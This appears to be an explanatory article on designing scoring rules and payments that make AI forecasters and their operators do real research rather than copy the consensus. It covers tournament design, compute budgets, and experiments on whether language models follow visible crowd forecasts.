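| 100% | 0.045K | $31.11 | $1.24 |

A 10% share is enough if a forecaster cares only about maximising its expected payment, because it won't give up four cents. But an operator may have other interests, such as winning customers with bold predictions, and four cents won't outweigh them. A 25% share looks like a sensible compromise, because it adds less than $2 to K and a copier that submits 0.90 loses 64 cents on average.

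### Paying only for improvement on the consensus

Even under the V-shaped rule, the copier earns $3.36 without doing any research. The payer can reduce this to zero by subtracting what the consensus forecast would have earned. Under the quadratic score, the payment then becomes K times the score difference that the payer used to test forecasters.

The subtraction doesn't change the incentive to do research, because the amount subtracted depends on the consensus and the outcome, and the forecaster's report affects neither. The copier and the researcher both lose 0.760K on average, so the gap between them is still 0.045K, and K must still be $31.11. But the researcher's expected payment falls from $25.04 to $1.40, which just covers its costs. If the payer set K at $20, copying would still be the better choice even though it earns nothing, because the researcher would earn 90 cents for $1.40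 of work.

The subtraction turns the V-shaped rule into an ordinary bet at the consensus odds. With the same $8.40 at stake between the high and low bets, a report above 0.40 wins $4.20 if the event happens and loses $2.80 if it doesn't. A report below 0.40 reverses these gains and losses, and a report of exactly 0.40 pays nothing. This is the same as buying or selling seven one-dollar contracts at 40 cents each. The researcher expects $2.10 after favourable news and $1.05 after unfavourable news, which again averages $1.40.

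Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) show in *Buying Opinions* that the payer can buy any research it wants, honestly reported, for no more than the research costs plus whatever the forecaster could have earned elsewhere. In their model, the forecaster can choose any kind of research, at a cost that depends on how far its beliefs move, and the payer sees neither the research nor the findings. The result holds even if the forecaster can walk away after seeing its findings, but it requires a forecaster that cares only about its average payment and that the payer can penalise heavily enough.

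### When the forecaster cannot lose money

Often the payer can't collect penalties. For example, nobody expects the maker of a bot in an online tournament to pay for a bad forecast. Economists call this limited liability, meaning that no payment to the forecaster can be negative.

Under the quadratic score, paying for improvements on the consensus and ignoring losses rewards forecasters for exaggerating. A forecaster that has done no research and believes the probability is 0.40 can report 1. It receives 0.36K if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so it expects 0.144K. A forecaster that does research also has a reason to exaggerate, since reporting 1 after favourable news and 0 after unfavourable news earns 0.164K on average. The gain from research drops from 0.045K to 0.020K, so K would have to be $70 to make research worth its cost. The payer would then give a forecaster that did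 no research an average of $10.08 a question, and would receive only forecasts of 0 or 1.

Without negative payments, the payer has to accept that copiers will earn something and try to keep the amount small. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, work out the cheapest way to do it. The payer offers one bet on each outcome. Each bet pays only if its outcome occurs, and the payment is a constant, α, divided by the outcome's prior probability. Every bet is then worth α to a copier. The constant is

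α = cost of research / (R − 1),

where R is the average, over the possible findings, of the largest ratio of posterior to prior for any outcome.

In the example, favourable news raises the chance that the event happens from 0.40 to 0.70, a ratio of 1.75. Unfavourable news raises the chance that it doesn't happen from 0.60 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.25. The expected ratio is 1.417, which makes α $3.36. The two bets therefore pay $8.40 and $5.60, the same as under the V-shaped rule above. That rule gives the strongest incentive for a given maximum payment and is also the cheapest way to buy the research when payments can't be negative.

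The payer still spends $4.76 on $1.40 of research. If the research settled the question completely, R would be 2 and the payer would spend twice the cost, the lowest possible ratio for a yes/no question. Papireddygari and Waggoner also don't cap payments, so the bet on a rare event can become very large.

A fee or deposit can solve much of the problem. If an operator wants a basic fee for taking the job, the payer can put some of it at risk. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that limited liability adds nothing to the cost of research when the forecaster's alternative earnings are high enough relative to what the payer asks it to learn. In the example, an operator that would turn down the job for less than $3.36 plus costs has to be paid that money anyway, so the payer can make it depend on the outcome.

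### When the payer doesn't know what research can reveal

A payer rarely knows in advance that research will lead to 0.70 or 0.25, but can still choose the V-shaped rule, which depends only on the prior. Chen and Yu consider a payer who knows the prior, has only a list of the kinds of research that might be available, and wants the strongest incentive in the worst case. The V-shaped rule is optimal here too, because it is the best rule for every kind of research on the list.

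Not knowing the prior is a more serious problem. If the payer puts the kink of the V in the wrong place, the gain in the example changes as follows.

| Position of the kink | Gain from research | K needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 0.30 | 0.048K | $29.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.103K | $13.65 |
| 0.40 (the prior) | 0.167K | $8.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.152K | $9.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.133K | $10.50 |

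With the kink at 0.25, the forecaster will choose the high bet whatever it finds, so it gains nothing from doing research. Errors in the other direction do less harm here because favourable news moves the belief further than unfavourable news. Li and colleagues prove that a misplaced kink reduces the gain by at most three times the size of the error, multiplied by K. For an error of 0.05, this bound is 0.15K, which is nearly the whole incentive, though the losses in the table are smaller.

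The quadratic score has no kink to misplace, so its gain in the example is 0.045K whatever the payer thinks the prior is. Li and colleagues show that if the payer must choose one bounded rule without knowing the prior, no rule can guarantee more than 32 times what the quadratic score guarantees. The bound is loose, but it means that the quadratic score's weakness comes largely from ignoring the prior. This result is another reason to mix some of the quadratic score into a V-shaped rule.

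Chen and Yu ran simulations with an unknown prior, in which research returned the true outcome with some probability and otherwise a random answer drawn from the prior. The V-shaped rule did worst. When research was reliable, the most even incentives came from rules they had computed for the purpose, with curves made of several straight pieces. The log score did best when research was unreliable.

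The familiar rules also do better when research comes in many small steps. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, Chen and Yu show that the quadratic score is the best smooth rule when each new piece of evidence moves the belief only slightly. The log score is the best smooth rule for a forecaster learning about a coin from repeated flips. Both results limit only the expected payment, so they allow large payments in unlikely cases. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) also looks at research done in stages. In that setting, the payer may do better to move the kink away from the prior, which gives the forecaster more reason to continue later on. In some cases the best rule isn't V-shaped.

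### When the payer doesn't know the cost

The payer also needs to know roughly what research costs. If it guesses $1 and sets K at $6, the forecaster will copy the consensus. If it guesses $3 and sets K at $18, it will get the research but pay more than twice what it needs to.

*Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Siyu Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a payer can find a good scoring rule over repeated rounds with the same forecaster. One of its procedures offers the forecaster a share of what the forecast is worth to the payer, then uses binary search to find the shares at which the forecaster switches from one level of research to the next. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of levels, and only slowly with the precision required. The procedure assumes that each extra level of research adds less information than the one before. *Provably Efficient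 Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) offers two more methods, one for a payer who wants a given level of confidence in the result and one for a payer with a fixed budget.

In the example, a payer who knew only that the right K was below $16 could find it to within a dollar in four offers. But the payer would have to know after each offer whether the forecaster had done the research, and might need a large batch of questions to tell from the reports alone. The forecaster would also have to take each offer at face value. An operator hoping for years of business would have good reason to copy the consensus during the trial, so that the payer concluded that research was expensive.

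### When the forecaster dislikes risk

So far the forecaster has cared only about its average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, by Ying Liu and Raimundo Saona, works out the best bounded rules for a forecaster that also dislikes risk. For a yes/no question, there is still a best rule with two bets, one for each side of the prior. The payments depend only on the prior and on how strongly the forecaster dislikes risk.

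The main change concerns payments that depend on the outcome but not on the report. Suppose the payer adds K/3 to both bets whenever the event does not happen. A high report then pays K if the event happens and K/3 if it doesn't, while a low report pays 0 or K. This extra money is wasted on a risk-neutral forecaster, because the expected gain from research stays at 0.167K while a copier's expected income rises from 0.40K to 0.60K. For a risk-averse forecaster, it works as insurance, paying K/3 instead of nothing when good research points to 0.70 and the event still doesn't happen.

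Liu and Saona give a formula that converts this insured version into the best rule for a risk-averse forecaster. The formula treats each payment as a lottery, so a payment of K/3 becomes a one-in-three chance of winning K. The payer then replaces the lottery with the certain sum that the forecaster would accept instead. If a forecaster would accept a certain 0.38K in place of an even chance of K, the K/3 becomes 0.237K, and the forecaster would pay up to 0.186K for the research. If the payer applies the same formula to the version without insurance, the forecaster would pay only up to 0.152K.

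When the forecaster is risk-averse, subtracting the consensus's score can therefore change both the best report and the value of research.

Some risk aversion can strengthen the incentive to do research, because research makes the payment less uncertain. In an example from Liu and Saona, a forecaster wins a prize for naming the right side of an even-odds question, or nothing if it is wrong, and research raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. A risk-neutral forecaster would pay up to 25% of the prize for the research, and a moderately risk-averse one would pay up to 26.3%. For an extremely risk-averse forecaster, the figure approaches zero, because it could still win nothing after doing the research.

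To use these formulas, the payer has to know how risk-averse the forecaster is. Liu and Saona show that if the payer doesn't know, the only useful rules that keep the forecaster honest however risk-averse it is pay a fixed prize for naming the more likely outcome. This amounts to a V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.50. In the example, a risk-neutral forecaster would need a prize of $10.50, not much more than $8.40. But if the consensus were 0.10 and research could raise the forecast only to 0.30, the more likely outcome would be the same either way, and no prize would be large enough to make the research worth its cost.

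Whitmeyer and Zhang find that a payer must always pay a risk-averse forecaster more than its research costs, because the payer has to expose the forecaster to risk and compensate it for bearing that risk.

### Applying this to an AI and its operator

These results apply to a forecaster that maximises its expected score or, if it is risk-averse, its expected utility. *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025) defines a rational agent as one that maximises its expected score. An operator that pays for its own searches and model calls comes reasonably close to this, especially if it answers hundreds of questions. The language model inside the system does not, since promises of money have had little detectable effect on how hard models work. The payer should therefore design the rule for the operator and let the operator configure the model.

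A payer that runs the model itself doesn't need a scoring rule to get the research done, because it can set the number of searches and pay for them. Whitmeyer and Zhang use this case, where the payer can observe the research and pay for it directly, as their benchmark for the lowest possible cost. The scoring rule matters when the payer buys forecasts from an outside operator whose work it can't see or whose activity logs it doesn't trust.

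The assumption most likely to fail is that the forecaster starts from the consensus the payer used. If the payer sets the kink at 0.40 on Monday and the market reaches 0.55 before Friday's deadline, an operator can look up the new price and choose the high bet. Its expected payment rises by 0.15K, from 0.40K to 0.55K, which is almost as much as the 0.167K it would have gained from research. The payer can prevent this by setting the kink at the market price when the forecast is submitted, as it should when testing forecasters.

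A model may also have its own opinion before doing any research. If it thinks the chance is 0.60 when the market's 0.40 is correct, it will confidently choose the high bet. Under the plain V-shaped rule, this mistake costs it nothing on average, because both bets are worth 0.40K at a true chance of 0.40. ForecastBench's baseline models made this kind of mistake when they adjusted the market price. If the rule included a quadratic share, the operator would lose money on such adjustments and have a reason to correct them.

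Whether the payer can impose penalties depends on the operator. A company selling forecasts under contract can leave a deposit or accept a fee that varies with its results. An anonymous entrant in an open competition can abandon a losing account and open another, so the payer has to assume it can't recover any money from the entrant. A bet at consensus odds with a quadratic share would buy the company's research at close to cost. With the anonymous entrant, the payer would have to use the version with no negative payments and accept that copiers will collect their $3.36.

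## Deciding how much computation to pay for

So far, the forecaster has only chosen between copying the consensus and spending $1.40 on research. In practice, an operator also chooses how much research to do. The operator can pay for one search or thirty, run the model once or ten times, or let the model reason for longer. Each addition costs money and usually improves the forecast by less than the one before. The payer therefore needs to know how accuracy rises with spending, and how the payment affects how much the forecaster spends.

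### What bot makers spend

In Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, 39 developers who entered bots in its tournaments in the fall 2025 season described how they had built their systems. Of these, 29 had won prizes. The winners made about 28 model calls per question, and the others made about 7. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 in the bottom half.

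The next survey found much weaker evidence that more computation helps. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covers the spring 2026 season and correlates each bot's average score with how its maker built it, using the 42 bots that forecast at least 100 scored questions. The correlation was +0.20 for the number of model calls and +0.17 for cost per question. Neither was statistically significant, nor was the correlation for any of the other 31 features after correcting for the number of tests. A sample of about 40 bots would detect a true correlation of 0.20 only about one time in four, so the spring results weaken the earlier finding but don't refute it.

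Both surveys are correlational. Developers who pay for more calls may also choose better models or work harder on their bots, and Metaculus expects many of the features to be confounded in this way. Total development hours, for example, correlated more strongly with the score (+0.32) than spending did.

More elaborate systems seem to be pulling ahead of simple bots. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all use the same simple prompt with different models. The best of them came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that fall and 18th in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Newer models may explain part of the gap, since the best of these bots in spring used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-scoring survey respondents used GPT-5.4.

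### What more computation buys

Experiments that vary the amount of research but keep the model fixed are better evidence. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 resolved Polymarket events, showing them only news published by each forecast date. Every model forecast more accurately when it could search, read articles and run code. GPT-5.5's Brier score fell from 0.698 to 0.564. (These scores sum the squared errors over every possible outcome, so they run higher than the yes/no scores in earlier sections.) In live tests by Alur and colleagues, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 3.6 times as large without search.

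Letting the model choose each search based on the results of the last one also helps. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 330 questions about world events in early 2026, asking each question one day before its answer became known. The model's top answer was right 31% of the time when it could search freely, and about half as often when it got only the articles returned by a single search on the question's title.

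Extra reasoning stops helping sooner. Goel and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings. Accuracy rose up to the second-highest setting, then stopped improving. The model made many more searches at the higher settings, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reasoning from that of searching.

Another way to spend more is to break a question into parts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 yes/no questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast using all of that material. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. If the payer offers K(1 − squared error) with K at $100, that improvement is worth 90 cents a question on average, which has to cover the cost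 of three to five extra rounds of research.

Even that figure is uncertain. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions, the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples, just short of the usual standard for significance. They also researched the subquestions two days after the main questions, so some of the improvement may come from fresher news.

Paying for more computation doesn't guarantee that a model learns more. Ye, Wang and colleagues measured how much new evidence each of 12 models wrote down as an event unfolded, and how much its forecasts improved between the first date and the last. The correlation between the two was 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the number of articles read and 0.31 for the number of searches. These figures are rough with only 12 models, but they suggest that a payer who rewards a long log of searches may get searches that find nothing.

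The same experiment shows how much of a forecaster's research can be repetition. GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast when it started afresh at each date and $3.90 when it had a notebook of its earlier findings, with no measurable change in accuracy. The market price, which the models never saw, scored 0.498, better than any of the 12 models in any setting. A payer who had access to the price would have spent $5.85 on a less accurate forecast, though perhaps one worth combining with the price.

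### How many samples a forecaster buys

Neyman and colleagues work out how much research a given payment produces, using the coin of unknown bias from the first section. The forecaster starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely, and each flip costs c. After n flips and k heads, its belief is

q = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

If the next flip lands heads, the belief rises by (1 − q)/(n + 3). If it lands tails, the belief falls by q/(n + 3). The forecaster gives heads a probability of q, so the average squared movement is

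q(1 − q)²/(n + 3)² + (1 − q)q²/(n + 3)² = q(1 − q)/(n + 3)².

Under the quadratic score, new information is worth K times the average squared movement of the belief. The forecaster should therefore flip again as long as

K q(1 − q)/(n + 3)² > c,

which means that it stops after about √(K q(1 − q)/c) flips. This rule looks only one flip ahead, but Neyman and colleagues prove that a forecaster that plans its whole sequence of flips makes almost the same number when flips are cheap.

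Suppose K is $100, each flip costs one cent, and the belief stays near 0.5. The first flip is worth $2.78, the tenth is worth 17 cents, and the fiftieth is worth slightly less than a cent, so the forecaster stops after about 50 flips, having spent about 50 cents.

If the payer quadruples K to $400, the forecaster buys about 100 flips, only twice as many. Its typical error falls only from 7 percentage points to 5, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips. To halve the original error, the payer would have to raise K sixteenfold, to $1,600. Cutting the price of a flip to one-sixteenth would have the same effect. Cheaper computation also reduces total spending on flips in this model. If the price of a flip falls by three-quarters, the forecaster buys twice as many and spends half as much.

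Some real forecasts closely resemble this model. Weather services run between 5 and 100 simulations from slightly different starting conditions, and the forecast chance of rain is roughly the share of simulations that produce rain. Each simulation corresponds to one flip in the model and takes computing time.

Repeated runs of an AI forecaster are a less exact match. Alur and colleagues found that single runs of their system were unstable, because a run might miss a key fact or use the wrong base rate, and that a plain average of several runs was hard to beat. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from run to run, so more runs won't help if every run misses the same court filing.

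The square root also applies to these repeats. If a system's runs typically land 10 points from their own long-run average, random variation adds 0.01/m to the squared error of an average of m runs. With K at $100 and each run costing 10 cents, the forecaster does best with √(100 × 0.01/0.10) runs, or about three. After that, it will probably gain more from a different kind of research than from a fourth run.

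### Which rule gives the most precision

The same argument works for any smooth scoring rule. What matters is how sharply the rule's curve of expected payments, H, bends at x, which H″(x) measures. The forecaster stops after about

n = √(x(1 − x)H″(x) / 2c)

flips, where x is the coin's true bias. For the quadratic score, H″ is 2K everywhere, which gives the result above. For a log score that pays L dollars per unit, H″ is L/(x(1 − x)). The two x(1 − x) terms cancel, so the forecaster buys about √(L/2c) flips whatever the bias. A V-shaped rule offers nothing for further flips once the belief is safely on one side of its kink.

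To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that every rule pays an average of zero to a forecaster that makes no flips, and the same average amount to one that knows the bias exactly. A quadratic score with K at $100 then matches a log score with L at about $43, because both pay the perfectly informed forecaster an average of $8.33 more than the uninformed one.

| True chance of heads | Flips under the quadratic score | Flips under the log score |
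|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 46 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 46 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 46 |

For the same average payment, the log score gets slightly less research on even questions and much more on lopsided ones.

Neyman and colleagues condense the comparison into a single number. After n flips the typical error is √(x(1 − x)/n). Putting in the formula for n and averaging over all possible biases gives

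index = ∫ (x(1 − x)/H″(x))^(1/4) dx, for x from 0 to 1.

When the cost c of each flip is small, the forecaster's average error is about 0.95 × index × c^(1/4), so a lower index is better. The best possible rule has an index of 0.253, compared with 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the quadratic score, and 0.296 for the spherical score, another proper rule.

Even these small gaps are expensive to close by raising payments, because the average error falls only with the fourth root of the payment. The quadratic score's average error is about 7% larger than the log score's. A payer using the quadratic score would have to pay about a third more to match the log score, and about 50% more to match the best rule.

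The ranking depends on which errors matter to the payer. A payer that mainly wants to avoid large errors can raise each error to a high power before averaging. At the sixteenth power, the quadratic score comes within 0.1% of the best rule and the log score falls about 2% short. The index also gives every bias equal weight, so a payer whose questions mostly have answers near 0 or 1 should favour the log score more strongly than the index implies.

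The index assumes that the forecaster pays for each flip, so it does not apply directly to training, where a model may not be charged for computation. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, models trained under different rules received the same number of training steps and attempts, but the model that wrote most during training generated about seven times as many tokens as the one that wrote least. Differences in accuracy between these models may therefore come from the amount of computation as well as from the rule.

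### Buying precision directly

Work on this problem began with Kent Osband's *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* in 1989. According to the survey of the field in Liu and Saona's *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Osband's forecaster buys precision at a constant cost c per unit. If precision T is one divided by the average squared error, the quadratic score again leads to a square root. The forecaster loses K/T to error and pays cT for research, and the total is smallest when T is √(K/c).

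In Robert Clemen's 2002 model, the forecaster collects samples as in the coin example but must choose how many before seeing any. Many AI systems work like this, because their developers fix the number of searches or runs in the code. In the coin example, with K at $100 and flips at one cent, the best fixed number is about 39. The flips and the remaining error then cost the forecaster about 80 cents on average, and deciding after each flip whether to continue would save only a few cents of that. The saving is probably larger on real questions, because one article can settle a question that might otherwise have taken twenty searches.

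A different payment rule is best when the payer wants an estimate of a quantity, such as next month's inflation rate. Liu and Saona report that Wu (2026) studies a forecaster that chooses how precisely to estimate such a quantity when each payment is capped. The rule that gets the most precision pays the maximum if the forecast is close enough to the true value, and nothing otherwise.

The payer still has to decide how close a forecast must be to earn the reward. If errors follow a bell curve, the reward for reducing the typical error (the standard deviation) is greatest when the payer accepts any forecast within one typical error of the truth. A payer who wants inflation forecasts with a typical error of 0.2 points should therefore pay for any forecast within 0.2 points. A forecaster with that precision would be paid about two times in three. The disadvantage is that missing by 0.3 points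 earns no more than missing by 3.

### Paying for several questions together

A payer with many questions can get more research for the same money by linking the payments. Suppose the payer has 20 unrelated questions, each with a consensus of 0.50. Research costs $1.40 per question and raises the forecaster's chance of naming the right side from 1/2 to 3/4. If the payer rewards each question separately, the prize for naming the right side must be at least $5.60, because 0.25 × $5.60 = $1.40. The payer must therefore set aside at least $112 for the 20 questions.

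Now suppose the payer offers one prize of $38.50 for getting at least 14 of the 20 right.

| | 20 prizes of $5.60 | One prize of $38.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Copier's expected payment | $56.00 | $2.22 |
| Researcher's expected payment | $84.00 | $30.25 |
| Researcher's expected payment after costs | $56.00 | $2.25 |

The single prize is just large enough to make research worthwhile, and it costs the payer about a third as much. It works because luck evens out over 20 questions. A copier has a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right by guessing, while a researcher has a 79% chance. Researching only some of the questions isn't worthwhile either.

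The example depends on the questions being unrelated. If they all concern the same election, a copier's chance of reaching 14 rises sharply. The payer must also collect all the forecasts before any question resolves, or a forecaster that can no longer reach 14 will stop working. A small operator may also dislike a one-in-five chance of earning nothing for $28 of research. Liu and Saona describe a more general version, studied by Hartline and co-authors (2023), in which tasks differ in cost and possible findings and the forecaster chooses which ones to work on. The forecaster may then do the cheap tasks and guess the rest, so the payer has to consider the expensive tasks when setting the target.

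### One report or several

When research is done in steps, finding nothing can be informative. Suppose a company has a 0.40 chance of listing its shares before March. Each search has a 30% chance of finding a draft filing if the company is going to list, and no chance if it isn't. The chance of a listing falls to 0.32 after one empty search, 0.25 after two, and 0.19 after three. A payment that suits a belief of 0.40 may not suit a belief of 0.19, so the payer might consider asking for reports along the way and changing the rewards over time.

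*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, by Yingkai Li and Jonathan Libgober, examines when that helps. In their model, a forecaster decides at each of a fixed number of dates whether to pay for another search. Whoever pays the forecaster sees neither the searches nor the findings, and wants the forecaster to keep searching for as long as possible.

Li and Libgober prove that a single final report is enough if any one of these conditions holds:

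- Finding nothing leaves the belief unchanged.
- Any find settles the question, as the filing does.
- Any find moves the belief in the same direction.

In the last two cases, the belief drifts as searches come up empty. A single scoring rule does at least as well at every date as reducing the reward for the outcome that is becoming more likely, because a lower reward later makes continuing less valuable and so weakens the forecaster's reason to start.

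Asking the forecaster to report along the way can help when each find is inconclusive and could point in either direction, and when finding nothing is also evidence. Interviews with a company's bankers might be like this. The payer can then keep the forecaster working longer by making the reward for reporting "nothing yet" fall over time. If that reward rose, the forecaster could stop searching, keep reporting "nothing yet" and wait for the larger payment. Interim reports help only when there are enough steps, and with two steps a single final report does just as well.

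A payer should ask for one final report unless it has a specific reason not to. Much of the evidence an AI forecaster looks for, such as a filing, a court ruling or an official figure, nearly settles the question once found.

### Setting a budget for each question

To decide how much research to buy for a question, the payer first needs to know V, the number of dollars it gains for each unit of squared error removed. It can find V by looking at the decisions that depend on the forecast. Suppose the payer faces a possible loss of $200 and can insure against it, but doesn't yet know the price of the insurance, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200. It will buy if the price is below $200 times the forecast. If the true chance of the loss is p and the forecast is x, it makes the wrong choice whenever the price falls between $200p and $200x. On average these mistakes cost $100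 × (x − p)², so V is $100, or half the amount at stake.

If the payer already knows the price of the insurance, research is worth something only when it could change the decision to buy. Suppose the insurance costs 30% of the possible loss. At the consensus forecast of 0.40, the payer would buy it. If research moved the forecast to 0.70, the payer would still buy it, but at 0.25 the payer would skip it and save an average of 5% of the possible loss. In the running example, research leads to 0.25 two times in three, so spending $1.40 on it is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds $42. If the insurance cost 80% of the possible loss, the payer would skip it whatever the research found, so the research would be worth nothing.

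The payer then needs to know how quickly accuracy improves with spending. It can run the forecaster on the same resolved questions at two budgets, blocking any news from after the forecast date. In the coin model, the squared error that research can still remove is roughly a/b, where b is the budget in dollars and a is a constant. Suppose the Brier score is 0.1500 at 50 cents a question and 0.1425 at $2. The difference of 0.0075 equals a × (1/0.50 − 1/2), so a is 0.005. The payer's total cost, Va/b + b, is lowest when

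b = √(Va).

| Value of removing one unit of squared error (V) | Best budget per question |
|---|---|
| $100 | $0.71 |
| $1,000 | $2.24 |
| $10,000 | $7.07 |

The payer needs at least two budgets, and a third would show whether the curve has this shape. The payer will also need many questions. Bosse and colleagues had 500 and could barely distinguish an improvement of 0.009, which is larger than the difference in this example.

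*SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search for answers, makes a similar comparison for questions with one correct answer. If a million tokens cost $1 and an extra correct answer is worth 20 cents, then 1,000 more tokens are worth buying only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least half a percentage point.

Even the best amount of research given by the formula may be worth less than it costs. Before spending 71 cents a question, a payer whose V is $100 should check that the researched forecast, or a mixture of it with the consensus, has a Brier score at least 0.0071 lower than the consensus alone. On heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues improved on the market's score by about 0.005 by mixing its forecasts with those of the AIA Forecaster. That improvement is worth 50 cents a question to this payer, and $5 to a payer whose V is $1,000.

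The payer also shouldn't divide the budget equally among questions. In the coin model, a question should get 30 flips if its true chance is 0.90 and 50 if it is 0.50. For forecasts that need regular updates, the payer should spend when there is news. In Ye, Wang and colleagues' replays, the Brier score improved by 0.071 between successive dates when the most new evidence appeared, and by only 0.007 when the least did.

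The forecaster can also decide after each round of research whether to pay for another. Another round is worthwhile if V times the expected squared movement of the forecast exceeds the round's price. If V is $100 and a round costs 10 cents, the forecaster should stop once a round typically moves the forecast by less than about 3 percentage points. It should average several runs before measuring that movement, because otherwise it may mistake random variation for new information and keep paying for more rounds.

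A payer that runs the model itself can set these limits directly, but one that uses an outside operator has to create the same incentive through K. If K equals V, the operator gains a dollar for every dollar of improvement and will choose the budget the payer would have chosen. To keep part of the gain, the payer can subtract the consensus's score and a fixed amount per question. If the operator won't accept the fixed deduction, the payer can set K at half of V. It then keeps half the value of any improvement on the consensus, and by the square-root rule the operator does only about 30% less research.

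## Running tournaments in which copying does not pay

A payer that hires one operator can set K to suit that operator's costs. A tournament organiser deals with dozens of operators, usually with a fixed prize pool, and has to decide what they can see, when they must answer, how to rank them and how to divide the money. A mistake in any of these decisions can make copying pay even when the score is proper.

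### Hiding the consensus

The simplest protection is to hide any forecasts that entrants could copy. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament for bots alongside one for ten professional forecasters, or Pros, with 99 scored questions in common. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots could see neither, and could answer only in the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus hid the bots' forecasts too. In early 2025, according to Wilson and Bash, it also hid the forecasts made in its Quarterly Cup, which shared some questions with the bot tournament.

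Timing can also discourage copying. Metaculus launched one question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after 90 minutes, so a bot had little time to wait for a crowd to form. Its main site does eventually show a crowd forecast, but Metaculus often scores each forecast as it stood when the crowd forecast appeared, so copying the crowd afterwards gains nothing on that score.

An organiser can hide the forecasts on its own site, but a bot that can search the web may still find a market price for the same event. One of the spring questions, for example, asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March, and people bet on events like that. Narrower questions are safer, such as another that asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a particular month. Metaculus writes some of the 300 to 500 questions in each season specially for the bots and takes others from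 its main site. It also runs a two-week contest called MiniBench, with about 60 questions and a $1,000 pool, in which software writes and resolves every question. This makes new questions easy to produce, which matters if the organiser has to keep ahead of the markets.

### How a visible crowd stops learning

Hiding forecasts may not be wasteful, even though it prevents entrants from learning from each other. The classic argument for this comes from a 1992 model by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In one version, an event is equally likely to happen or not, and each entrant privately finds a clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Entrants answer yes or no in turn, and each sees the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

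The first entrant follows its clue. If the second gives the same answer, the third has two answers to weigh against its single clue, so it repeats that answer even if its own clue favors the other one. Every later entrant is in the same position, so no later clue affects the crowd's answer. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out, and the third entrant follows its own clue as the first did.

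An entrant whose clue contradicts the only answer so far has evenly balanced evidence. If it tosses a coin, the chances after two answers are

both wrong: 0.30 × (0.30 + 0.70/2) = 0.195
both right: 0.70 × (0.70 + 0.30/2) = 0.595

and otherwise the process starts again. The crowd therefore locks onto the wrong answer with probability 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%, however many entrants there are. (If undecided entrants trust their own clue instead of tossing a coin, the figure is 16%.) A single clue is wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of a thousand entrants is barely better than one. Three entrants who pooled their clues would be wrong 22% of the time, and ten would be wrong about 10% of the time.

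Entrants in forecasting tournaments report probabilities, which largely removes this problem. The first entrant reports 0.70 if its clue points to yes. The second then reports 0.84 if its clue also points to yes and 0.50 if it doesn't, so later entrants can work out each clue from the reports. The tenth report therefore reflects all ten clues.

But this assumes that every entrant still pays for a clue. A clue moves the belief less as the crowd becomes more confident, so it is worth less under the quadratic score. With K at $40:

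| Belief before buying a clue | Value of the clue |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | $1.60 |
| 0.70 | $1.16 |
| 0.84 | $0.48 |
| 0.93 | $0.13 |

If a clue costs $1.40, the first entrant buys one and reports 0.70 or 0.30. The second sees that report, so a clue is worth only $1.16 to it, and it copies the report instead of buying. Every later entrant does the same. The organiser collects a hundred identical forecasts that rest on one clue and favour the wrong side 30% of the time. Better reasoning would not solve this problem, because every entrant is already acting rationally and using the evidence it has. If the organiser hides all forecasts until the deadline, each entrant starts from 0.50 and buys its own clue, and pooling just ten of those clues cuts the error to 10%.

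Copying also makes the crowd forecast slower to reflect news. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, observe that people who enter the crowd average on many questions to pick up points rarely update their forecasts. If 80 of 100 entrants copied 0.40 last month and the other 20 now report 0.70, the mean rises only to 0.46 and the median doesn't move. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in its crowd median, which reduces the problem.

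### Whether language models follow the crowd

Models might also follow a visible forecast further than the evidence justifies. Experiments disagree about this.

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave language models 8,868 reports by stock analysts and asked for the models' own ratings. Each report opens with a sentence giving the analyst's rating (bullish, neutral or bearish). GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when Hu and Zhao deleted that sentence and 94.6% when they left it in. When they replaced the rating with a false one, GPT-5 gave the false rating 33.5% of the time, and the average across the models in their results was 38%. GPT-5 had disagreed with the analyst on only 12.6% of reports when it saw no rating, so it would have matched the false rating by coincidence on at most 12.6%. The false rating must therefore have changed its answer on at least a fifth of the reports.

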